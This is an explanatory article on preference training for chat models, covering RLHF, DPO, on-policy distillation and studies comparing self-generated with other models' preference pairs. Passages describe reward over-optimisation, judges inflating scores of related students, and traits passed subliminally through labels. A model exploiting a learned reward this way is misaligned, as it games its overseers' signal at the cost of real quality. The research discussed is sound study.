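# Self-generated preference data: does it align a model to human preferences or reinforce the reward model's biases?

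## How preference training works and what is in dispute

Preference training comes late in the making of a chat model, after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers to instructions. Preference training then shifts the model towards whichever of two answers a labeller marked as better. Comparisons became the standard signal because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to give one an absolute mark, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow*.

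The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces it from a 2017 experiment with Atari games to InstructGPT, whose 2022 recipe OpenAI adapted for ChatGPT. In that recipe, people compared the answers. In many later recipes, the model being trained writes both answers and another model picks the better one. Defenders like using the model's own answers because it learns from its own behaviour instead of copying a larger model. Critics worry that it may learn the labelling model's mistakes.

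### One pair, from prompt to update

Suppose a developer gives the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" to a model that has just finished supervised fine-tuning (the SFT model). A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, so sampling twice usually produces two different texts. The first sample explains in two sentences that starch recrystallises faster at fridge temperatures. The second is three times as long, has headings and bullet points, and attributes staling to the dry air, which is a common mistake.

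A labeller marks one of two responses as chosen and the other as rejected, forming a preference pair. The labeller can be a person, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is trained on earlier pairs to give each response a numerical score. If the labeller chooses a short answer over a long one, training adjusts the model's parameters to make the short answer more probable relative to the long one. Because the same parameters produce the answers to every other prompt, the update also affects responses that resemble these two. A full run repeats this step many thousands of times. InstructGPT's training used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert.

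In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It starts out identical to the SFT model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, to measure how far the policy has moved.

### From choices to scores

To learn from choices, a training algorithm needs some assumption about how choices arise. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of a labeller preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

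P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other is preferred with a probability of about 0.73, and one that scores 2 points higher with a probability of about 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores have no absolute meaning. The model is an idealisation that cannot represent circular preferences or two groups of people who want different things, and Dong and colleagues defend it only as a useful approximation.

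Training a reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices probable. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The network usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with one extra linear layer that outputs a single number, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*. If it first scores the short bread answer at 0.2 and the long one at 0.5, it gives the labeller's actual choice a probability of about 0.43, for a loss of 0.85. Training raises the short answer's score relative to the long one's, and when the short answer leads by 2, the loss is down to 0.13. The pair doesn't show why the labeller chose the short answer, so the network could fit this example by favouring either correct answers or short ones.

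### The objective and its optimum

A policy that simply maximised the learned score would drift towards odd text that happens to score well. So the standard objective charges for distance from the reference model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and E is an average over prompts and the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over these responses, and is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from π_ref, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

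This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into E[r − β log(π / π_ref)]. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising E[log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)))]. The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum over all responses, Z(x), repairs that and leaves behind a term, −log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy. What remains is a KL divergence between the policy and a fixed distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

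π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the two bread answers are the only possible ones. The SFT model gives the short one with probability 0.4 and the long one with probability 0.6, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The short answer's probability then rises to 0.64 with β = 1 and to 0.97 with β = 0.25.

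This formula multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by an exponential of the reward. A response that the SFT model would almost never write therefore needs a very large reward to become common, and any error in the reward is exponentiated too.

### Three ways to use the reward

Z(x) sums over every possible text, so nobody can compute it for a real model, and practical methods approach the optimum indirectly. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty. If the result is higher than a running estimate of the expected score, PPO makes the response's tokens (word fragments) more probable, and otherwise less. It stops pushing a token once the token's probability has moved more than a set fraction from its value at sampling time. The policy always trains on its own responses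 in PPO, and a reward model usually scores them, regardless of who labelled the original pairs.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Solving the formula for the optimum gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so the unknown Z(x) cancels. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

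L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)])

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the largest steps on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO still contains a reward model, because the log-ratio acts as an implicit one, and it can misfit the labels just as a separate network can. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, and the loss can be computed equally well on pairs that another model wrote. This is largely why researchers began to debate whether it matters which model wrote the responses.

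Best-of-N sampling generates N responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy's parameters. Lambert distinguishes it from rejection sampling, which then fine-tunes the model on the selected responses.

### Who writes and who labels

Arguments about "synthetic" or "AI-generated" preference data tend to confuse the choice of who writes the two responses with the choice of who labels the pair. In a self-generated (or on-policy) pair, both responses come from the policy or its SFT model, while in an off-policy pair they come from other models or from people. A developer can make the two choices independently, which gives four combinations.

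Having people label a model's own responses is close to the original form of RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers talked to Anthropic's models and saw two candidate responses at each turn. They chose the better response in the helpfulness task and the worse one in a separate task that collected data on harmful behaviour. Anthropic gave the workers newly trained models about once a week.

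Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts the price of one at roughly a dollar or more as of 2026, and one from a frontier model at less than a cent. Dong and colleagues, writing for open-source developers without that sort of budget, kept the self-generated responses but replaced the human annotators with a preference model trained on public datasets.

| | People label | A model labels |
|---|---|---|
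| **The policy's own responses** | Bai and colleagues: crowdworkers compare two responses from Anthropic's current models | Dong and colleagues: the current policy writes, and a trained preference model picks |
| **Other models' or people's responses** | Rafailov and colleagues: DPO on public, human-labelled pairs when the SFT model behind them is unavailable | Zephyr, an open chat model of 2023: DPO on other models' responses, with a stronger model's ratings |

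Real recipes don't fit neatly into these cells. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, mixes the model's own responses into a larger pool from other models. Dong and colleagues trained their preference model on public datasets that include both Anthropic's human comparisons and UltraFeedback, which a frontier model rated. Human judgement therefore reaches their policy only indirectly, through a preference model that also learned from a machine's ratings. Even in the top left cell, where people label the pairs, a reward model fitted to their labels scores the policy during reinforcement learning.

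*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed dataset, from online RLHF, which collects new comparisons during training. An offline dataset can still be self-generated if the SFT model wrote it. But the policy changes with every update, so those pairs become less on-policy as training continues.

### The two claims

Defenders of self-generated pairs claim that they train the SFT model on its own behaviour and avoid distillation, which is training a model to reproduce the outputs or judgements of another, usually larger, model. Lambert gives a mild form of the argument: DPO and its relatives need at least some on-policy responses so that they adjust text the model would really produce. If another system wrote both responses, much of the update changes the probability of text the policy would rarely have produced anyway.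 For data from another source, Rafailov and colleagues propose first fine-tuning a reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to that source. This workaround still means imitating somebody else's text before preference training begins.

How much the claim covers depends on the words "or the judgements" in the definition. A policy that writes both responses copies no outside text, by construction, but the verdicts on them may still come from another model. In on-policy distillation, as Lambert describes it, the smaller model writes every word and a larger one only rates each token. Using a large model to judge self-generated pairs is similar but coarser, because the judge gives only one verdict per pair.

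Critics claim that errors in a learned reward model pass into the policy. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect policy learning. The argument is that the objective contains only the learned score, so the optimiser cannot distinguish high scores that reflect quality from those that reflect mistakes. A stronger version of the claim is that, past some point, further optimisation keeps raising the learned reward while the quality it stands for falls, which is called over-optimisation.

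Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human preference labels are noisy but have little bias, while model-generated labels have little noise but more bias. If that is right, the errors in model-generated labels are more worrying, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many pairs and consistent ones do not.

Both claims can be true because they concern different factors of the same formula. The defenders' claim is about π_ref, the source of the candidate responses, while the critics' is about exp(r/β), which determines which candidates become more likely. Suppose the reward model scores the long, mistaken answer to the bread question higher. Training then makes the dry-air explanation more common, even though both answers came from the SFT model, without any imitation of a larger model's prose. Now suppose a panel of food chemists labels pairs written by a much larger model and makes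 no errors. The reward is accurate, but the policy still learns to write like the larger model.

A strong result from training on self-generated pairs does not show that the reward model that labelled them is unbiased. Evidence that a reward model is biased is also not a reason to prefer off-policy pairs, because the same model could have labelled those too.

The usual measures, win rates and reward gaps, need careful interpretation. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. The judge is often a language model with its own biases. Lambert notes that GPT-4 has a known bias towards longer responses, which is why many researchers report length-controlled win rates, adjusted for response length. If the judge shares a bias with the reward model, the policy can drift towards that bias and its win rate will go up. A reward gap is the mean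 reward of responses that have some trait, such as bullet points, minus the mean reward of responses that lack it. A positive gap shows that the trait is associated with higher scores, but not that those scores are mistaken, since better answers may have more bullet points.

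## What a larger model still contributes when the responses are self-generated

The standard way to make self-generated pairs is to sample several responses to each prompt from the SFT model, score them with a reward model, and mark the highest scorer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. The developer then trains the model on these pairs with DPO or a similar method. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses this recipe in its "Instruct" setup. (SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and uses a response's average log-probability per token as its implicit reward.) An off-the-shelf chat model of 7 or 8 billion parameters writes five responses to each prompt, and PairRM, a small ranking model, scores them. The developers create all the pairs before training starts and don't refresh them as the policy changes.

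Suppose five answers to the bread question score 0.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.3. Training uses the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and ignores the other three. It also ignores the scores themselves, because the loss depends only on which answer was chosen. The SFT model wrote both answers, so for this prompt the labeller contributes only the choice of one ordered pair out of 20, which is at most 4.3 bits of information.

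Earlier open recipes started from a fixed pool of other models' responses. The best-known pool is *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, from a range of language models. GPT-4 rated every response on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on this dataset. They paired each top-rated response with a rejected response chosen at random from the other three, to keep the pairs diverse and make the task harder.

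*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) returns to sampling from the SFT model itself but selects the responses differently. It draws 16 responses per prompt and keeps every pair whose rewards r₁ and r₂ satisfy σ((r₁ − r₂)/τ) > η, where τ scales the difference and η is a threshold. If τ is 1 and η is 0.85, r₁ must exceed r₂ by about 1.7. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, so one prompt can supply many training examples.

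| | Who writes | Responses per prompt | Who scores | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunstall and colleagues | Other models | 4 | GPT-4 | Highest against a random other |
| Meng and colleagues, "Instruct" | The SFT model | 5 | PairRM | Highest against lowest |
| Khaki and colleagues | The SFT model | 16 | A 6.9-billion-parameter reward model | All with a large enough reward gap |

### The case for calling it an alternative to distillation

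Khaki and colleagues argue that because the SFT model writes the responses, training aligns that model's behaviour to human preference "rather than distilling knowledge from a larger model or human annotations". But their reward model learned from human annotations, so the statement makes sense only as a claim about where the responses come from.

Meng and colleagues regenerate the responses for a different reason, which is to reduce the distribution shift between the SFT model and the preference training data. A related argument is that errors build up over a long response. A student trained only on a teacher's text has never had to continue from its own mistakes, so one bad token makes the next more likely. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert takes the mathematics from imitation learning. If the student disagrees with the teacher at a rate ε per step on the teacher's text, the loss over L steps of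 its own text can grow as εL². Training on its own text reduces this bound to εL, so a response ten times as long raises the bound tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Lambert calls this more of an analogy for language models, whose token losses compare distributions instead of counting right and wrong moves.

This is a good argument for having the student generate the responses, but not for removing the teacher. DAgger, the algorithm behind the better bound, relies on an expert to label the correct action at each state the learner reaches.

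The word "distillation" also has more than one meaning. In the narrow technical sense, Lambert explains, a student learns to match a teacher's full output distribution. Tunstall and colleagues use the word more broadly. In the preference stage of their method, "distilled direct preference optimisation", the teacher, GPT-4, scores responses that other models wrote, so "distillation" at that stage refers to the labelling. A developer who replaces those responses with the policy's own but keeps GPT-4 as the labeller is still distilling in this broader sense.

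### Second-hand verdicts and second-hand text

A larger model's judgments can also reach the policy through a reward model trained on them. Hugging Face's *PairRM* (2023) page lists UltraFeedback among the training datasets for the SimPO labeller, along with human comparisons from Anthropic and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models. UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, so they helped shape the scorer that picked the chosen responses, although GPT-4 wrote none of those responses. PairRM is much smaller than the policies whose responses it scores, so a labeller's size is a poor guide to whether a larger model influenced the labels.

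This influence can be useful. *UltraFeedback* reports that a reward model trained on its dataset alone predicted human preferences more accurately than open-source baselines, by more than 6.3 per cent on average. The reward model evidently learned a good deal about human preferences from GPT-4's ratings.

Labels and feedback from a larger model may also teach a bias towards that model's own responses. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that judge models fine-tuned on a teacher's preference labels and written feedback rank the teacher's responses too highly, and that both the labels and the feedback contribute. A self-generated pool contains no responses from the teacher, so a judge with this bias can't favour them directly. It could still favour the policy's samples that look most like the teacher's, though the experiment did not test that.

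RS-DPO's claim about larger models holds up better when its data is traced this way. Khaki and colleagues start from Llama-2-7B, fine-tune it on about 9,000 human-written conversations, and score its samples with a reward model of roughly the same size. They train one version of that reward model only on WebGPT, a set of long answers to questions in which people marked the better answer. With that version, the preferences come from people, so the claim is close to true for the labels as well as the text.

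Training a model on its own responses is a weaker guarantee when some of its behaviour came from another model. Before preference training, Tunstall and colleagues fine-tuned their model on UltraChat, a set of dialogues that GPT-3.5-Turbo generated. When they used the whole set, the model tended to open with "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car, so they filtered the data to remove the habit. Preference pairs sampled from that first model would have been self-generated but would still have contained another model's mannerism. Meng and colleagues started from off-the-shelf chat models and say they don't know how those models were trained.

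### On-policy distillation: a grade for every token

On-policy distillation is the clearest case of a teacher that writes nothing and still supplies the whole training signal. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by an AI company, describes a version that needs no reward model and no labelled pairs. The student samples a response, and the program records the probability that the student gave to each token it picked. Then the teacher processes the same text once, which yields the probability that the teacher would have given to each of those tokens in the same place. The token's grade is the difference of the logarithms:

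A_t = log π_T(a_t | s_t) − log π(a_t | s_t)

Here a_t is the token, s_t is the prompt plus everything the student has written so far, π is the student and π_T is the teacher. A positive grade makes the token more probable and a negative one makes it less probable.

Suppose the student is explaining why bread goes stale and writes "dry air". It gave "dry" a probability of 0.30 and the teacher would have given it 0.003, so the grade is log(0.003/0.30), or about −4.6, a heavy penalty. After "dry", both models give "air" a probability of 0.9, so that word gets a grade of zero. If the student had written "starch" with a probability of 0.2 where the teacher would have given it 0.6, the grade would have been about +1.1.

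Averaging the negative of these grades over the student's own samples gives the reverse KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_T) = E[log π(a_t | s_t) − log π_T(a_t | s_t)]

It is "reverse" because the average is taken over what the student writes. In ordinary distillation, the average is taken over what the teacher writes, so the student has to cover everything the teacher might produce. The reverse version penalizes the student only for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability, so the student tends to settle on one of the teacher's usual answers. Thinking Machines also score each token on its own, without penalizing it for later tokens.

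In one example, a small student model answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan by treating it as arithmetic, overlooking that the ice melts. The teacher, which has 235 billion parameters, gives the heaviest penalties to the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from the text before it.

The method fits into the objective from the previous section. Take the reward for a whole response to be r = log(π_T / π_ref) and set β to 1. Then

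E[log π_T − log π_ref] − E[log π − log π_ref] = −KL(π ‖ π_T)

With the reward log(π_T / π_ref), the reference model cancels, and the best possible policy is the teacher itself. The formula for the optimum gives the same result: π_ref · exp(log(π_T / π_ref)) = π_T. So distillation is possible even when the reward is applied only to the policy's own text, because some rewards can, in principle, turn the policy into a copy of another model.

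In practice the student copies the teacher only partly, because the teacher grades only the tokens the student samples. Thinking Machines therefore begin with a student that has already trained on text from a strong reasoning model. In their main experiment, such a student scored 60 per cent on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on-policy distillation raised this to 70 per cent in about 150 steps. Reinforcement learning without a teacher reached a similar score with much more compute, so the grades may partly have drawn out abilities the student already had. The teacher in that run was better trained than the student but the same size, at 8 billion parameters.

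Thinking Machines describe this reward as "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour that the teacher assigns high probability to. That is true because the goal is to match the teacher, and the divergence measures this directly. But if the teacher gives the dry-air explanation, the student will learn it, and the training curve will not show the error.

Lambert points out that per-token grading requires the student and teacher to split text into the same tokens, which largely limits it to models from the same family. Judging whole responses doesn't require this, so any model can label any other model's pairs.

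### How much taste a verdict carries

At 4.3 bits per prompt, a labeller's choices for all 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts would fit into about 35 kilobytes. These choices can still convey a consistent preference, such as one for bullet points, because it takes few bits to express and the labeller can repeat it on thousands of prompts.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a judge inflates a student model's score when the judge is related to the model that produced the student's training data. They call this inflation preference leakage. In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small pretrained model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

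Their leakage score measures how much more each of two judges favours the student it taught than the other judge does. A score of zero would mean the judges agreed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions, GPT-4o preferred the GPT-4o-trained student in 55.1 per cent of comparisons, and Gemini preferred it in only 36.8 per cent. The average of the two is 45.95 per cent, and GPT-4o's figure is about 20 per cent above it. The Gemini-trained student got 63.2 per cent from Gemini and 44.9 per cent from GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is about 17 per cent above the average. The mean of the two excesses is 18.4 per cent. Averaged with a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the score for this pair was 23.6 per cent.

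Those students had copied their teachers' prose. In a more relevant experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the student on human-written answers instead. They then took two responses to each prompt, asked each large model which was better, and used DPO to train the student on those judgments. The average leakage score fell to 5.2 per cent, with 7.7 per cent on Arena-Hard and 2.7 per cent on AlpacaEval.

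That is some evidence that labels alone pass on a labeller's taste, but it is thin because it covers only one small model and one pair of labellers. The same measure was −2.7 per cent when the researchers showed the student a few of the large models' answers as examples, without training it on them, and −0.1 per cent for students of GPT-4o and Llama, so values of a few points can arise with no visible leakage. The paper's main text also doesn't make clear which model wrote the two responses, so it is hard to treat the result as a test of self-generated pairs in particular. The gap between 23.6 and 5.2 is large enough to be stronger evidence that copying a teacher's answers transmits much more of its taste than learning from its choices does.

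Presentation accounts for much of the leakage. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to neutralise their style, leakage in a GPT–Gemini comparison fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Neutralising the format instead brought it down to 9.8. A labeller can reward style and format without writing the responses itself, as long as the policy's samples vary in them. If one bread answer has headings and another doesn't, a labeller that favours headings can choose the one that has them.

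Another of their experiments shows why the starting model's history matters. A student that had learned from a large model's answers wrote new answers, and a second student learned from those. The leakage score was 19.3 per cent with the same prompts and 22.3 per cent with different ones, somewhat below the 23.6 per cent for a student that learned directly from the large model's answers. The second student therefore picked up most of the large model's preferences from text that the large model had not written.

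The SimPO models learned from a labeller whose training data included GPT-4's ratings, and GPT-4 Turbo then judged them on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. Some of their gain on these benchmarks may reflect a tendency of both GPT-4 models to favour similar responses. That is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since Meng and colleagues also report that their strongest model, which used a different labeller, rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where people vote.

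Labels may carry traits that have nothing to do with the text being judged. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, report that a biased judge's labels shifted a neutral student that had written every response itself, though the effect varied by trait. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar transfer through a judge's scores when the judge was the student's own base model, but detected none when the judge came from another model family. On present evidence, this is a concern for closely related models rather than for a labeller from an unrelated developer.

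### Rewriting the policy's answers

A larger model can also edit the policy's responses. Lambert mentions edited completions as a feature of more complex synthetic-data pipelines. In preference training, the edited version would be the chosen response and the original the rejected one. Such a pair is not strictly self-generated, although the policy may still have generated most of the words.

Under the DPO loss, a small edit by a larger model can account for the whole difference between the chosen and rejected responses, even when the policy wrote 95 per cent of the answer. The loss compares the log-ratio log(π / π_ref) for the two responses, which is a sum over tokens, so the terms for any shared opening cancel. If the larger model keeps the first 80 words of the bread answer and then replaces "dry air" with "recrystallised starch", those 80 words contribute nothing to the update. The policy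 learns only from the replacement and the text after it.

### Finding a direction without a stronger labeller

Some methods don't use a stronger model at any of these points, but they still need a way to decide which response counts as better. In some, the policy judges its own pairs. Others construct each pair so that the preferred response is known in advance.

RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), introduced in 2023, uses prompts to create preference pairs. It gives one model two versions of the same request, one with a cue for the desired trait, such as harmlessness, and one with a cue for its opposite. The response to the first version becomes the chosen one without any scoring. A preference model learns from these pairs and then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The preferences reflect the cues a person wrote and what the model already associates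 with those words. If the cue for "helpful" also makes answers longer, the longer answer will be the chosen one in every pair, and the preference model will have no way to distinguish helpfulness from length.

In SynPO (2024) and SGPO (2025), the model learns to improve its own drafts, and each improved draft becomes the chosen response while the original becomes the rejected one. SynPO starts with a small set of prompts and good answers, from which the model learns both to invent new prompts and to refine its responses. In SGPO, a single model both writes and improves the responses, and it learns to make modest, recognisable improvements by referring to the answers in its supervised fine-tuning data. Both methods treat a response as better when it is closer to these reference answers, so whoever wrote the answers determines what counts as an improvement. If people wrote them, no larger model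 is involved, but if the developer collected them from a stronger model, the method is distilling that model through its example answers.

Lambert describes a newer approach, on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has a hint in its context that the student won't have in use. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, trained its Composer 2.5 model this way. A judge checked the model's attempts against a list of common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. The model then learned to produce without the hint what it would produce with it. The same model writes the responses and grades their tokens, but the preferences come from the list of bugs and the judge that decides when an entry applies.

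## Whether self-generated pairs train a model better than other models' responses

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training on self-generated pairs with training on other models' pairs for five open models, keeping the prompts and labeller the same. Which worked better depended on the model. A first round on self-generated pairs raised one model's score three times as much as a round on other models' pairs, but raised another's less than half as much.

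### The same prompts and labeller, different writers

The three main models had very different prior training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a chat model that Meta had already trained on human preferences. "Zephyr" here means a model from the Zephyr project that had undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but no preference training. Phi-2 is a pretrained model with 2.7 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues trained it for one epoch of SFT.

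The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback and were paired as they were for Zephyr's original training, but Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-4's labels with new ones from PairRM, the SimPO labeller. For the self-generated pairs, the current policy generated two responses to each of the same prompts, and PairRM chose between them. Each model then went through two rounds of DPO, with either self-generated or off-policy pairs in each round, covering all four possible sequences. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 against GPT-4's responses, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, with the average response length in characters in brackets.

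| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 (1,924) | 8.1 (824) | 5.8 (915) |
| Other models' | 27.7 (1,605) | 20.8 (1,903) | 6.0 (983) |
| Its own | 34.0 (2,014) | 13.7 (1,278) | 4.2 (961) |
| Other models', then other models' | 27.8 (1,723) | 23.8 (1,757) | 6.4 (1,077) |
| Other models', then its own | 40.6 (2,094) | 33.3 (2,575) | 4.9 (995) |
| Its own, then other models' | 36.4 (2,010) | 22.2 (1,656) | 5.7 (991) |
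| Its own, then its own | 44.5 (2,473) | 19.2 (1,746) | 5.6 (946) |

Llama gained more from its own pairs at every starting point. Zephyr gained more from other models' pairs at first, but after one round on them, it gained 12.5 points from its own pairs and only 3.0 from a second round on other models' pairs. Zephyr finished at 33.3 when it trained on other models' pairs first and then its own, compared with 19.2 when it used its own throughout.

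The second round of off-policy training may have been at a disadvantage. Sun and colleagues describe a single off-policy dataset, so the second round presumably reused the same pairs, while a second self-generated round always produces new ones.

The Phi-2 column is weak evidence either way. At a win rate near 5 per cent on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the standard error is about 0.8 points if each comparison counts as a simple win or loss. The drop from 5.8 to 4.2 is only twice that, and the baseline also has sampling error. A safer reading is that neither kind of pair improved Phi-2 much.

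Training changed the length of both models' responses. Zephyr's responses more than doubled in length after a round on UltraFeedback and tripled after a further round on its own pairs. Training on other models' pairs made Llama's responses a sixth shorter. Llama's raw win rate fell from 24.5 to 22.9, while its length-controlled win rate rose by 3.1 points, so whether off-policy training helped it in the first round depends on the length adjustment.

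### The two-stage explanation

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing preference training into two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the model's own samples rarely include responses the labeller would rate highly, so it needs diverse pairs that show what the labeller likes. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", the model already writes reasonably well and gains more from high-quality pairs. On this account, Llama was in the second stage from the start, Phi-2 never left the first, and Zephyr entered the second after a round of training on UltraFeedback.

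An explanation like this could fit almost any result after the fact, but Sun and colleagues add a score that a developer can compute before training. For each prompt, the developer takes two responses from the policy and two from the off-policy dataset, then uses PairRM to compare each policy response with each off-policy one. If the policy's responses win more than half of these comparisons, the developer trains the policy on its own pairs, and otherwise on the off-policy pairs. With 2,000 prompts, this takes about 3 per cent of the computation of one training epoch.

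The reasoning behind the score starts from an ideal text distribution π_G that satisfies

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(log π_G(y₁|x) − log π_G(y₂|x))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this makes π_G(y|x) proportional to exp(r(x, y)). The better source of pairs is the one whose ranking of responses is closer to π_G's. Nobody can compute the probabilities that a mixed pool of writers would give to a response, so Sun and colleagues assume that each source gives higher probability to its own responses than to the other source's. A source's ranking of a pair then matches the labeller's exactly when its own response wins, so the better source is the one whose responses win more often.

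Before training, the policy's responses won 62 per cent of comparisons with other models' responses for Llama, 40 per cent for Zephyr and 23 per cent for Phi-2. In each case, the source that won more comparisons then gave the better training pairs. This held in eight of the nine cases tested, which covered three starting points for each model. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs. PairRM preferred the policy's responses 58 per cent of the time, but its own pairs added only 5.5 points, while other models' pairs added 8.5. GPT-4 Turbo preferred Zephyr's samples to UltraFeedback's chosen responses only 46 per cent of the time, so the two judges may have disagreed about which source was better.

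The rule also made six correct predictions across two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, although Pythia's win rate stayed below 3 per cent. With SLiC-HF, a different preference-training loss, the rule did well overall but failed badly once. It selected self-generated pairs for a Llama model that had been trained on UltraFeedback, and training on them cut the win rate from 28.9 to 12.7 per cent.

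The score only measures which source PairRM likes better. Its success is what one would expect if diversity had nothing to do with it and models simply learned more from better responses. To separate the two, Sun and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write pairs for Zephyr. GPT-4 Turbo preferred these responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones 59 per cent of the time, but the two responses in each pair were much more alike. (Sun and colleagues measure diversity within a pair by how far apart a model's log-probabilities for the two responses are.)

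| Starting point | UltraFeedback pairs | Llama's pairs | Zephyr's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr before preference training | +12.7 | +5.4 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr after a round on UltraFeedback | +3.0 | +8.6 | +12.5 |

In the first row, the better responses produced less than half the gain, which is evidence against the simple view that better responses train a better model. This doesn't establish that diversity was the reason, because UltraFeedback pairs usually contain responses from two different models, and the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses may also be larger.

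The same experiment comes closest to isolating the value of a model's own text, because Llama's pairs and Zephyr's pairs are about equally uniform. Zephyr gained as much from Llama's responses as from its own in the first round, but 4 points more from its own in the second. Llama scored slightly higher than Zephyr on AlpacaEval at that stage (24.6 against 20.8), so the difference is unlikely to come from Zephyr writing better responses. Self-generated text seems to have some value in itself, at least for a model that has already learned the basics of the labeller's preferences.

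These findings are all relative to PairRM's preferences. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that if the labeller is weak or biased, their rule would select the data that best trains a model to match the labeller, even though that data might be a poor choice for matching people's preferences.

### How good the responses are

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison from a closely related SFT model, also a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model, wrote several responses to each prompt, and the best was paired with the worst according to ArmoRM, a reward model. The smaller model did clearly better when trained on these pairs than on pairs it had written itself. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an early-stage model needs diverse sources, since all the outside responses came from one model. The result may differ from Sun and colleagues'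 because of the outside model's strength, or because the best and worst of several samples differ more than two random ones.

For models already trained for chat, self-generated pairs still gave better results, but the margin depended on which model wrote the other responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.1 with its own pairs and 46.9 with Qwen's, and scored 35.2 and 35.1 on Arena-Hard. Sun and colleagues had found a gap of more than 6 points for the same model. The labeller changed as well as the writer, so the difference can't be attributed to the responses alone, but much of that gap plausibly reflects the lower quality of UltraFeedback's 2023 responses.

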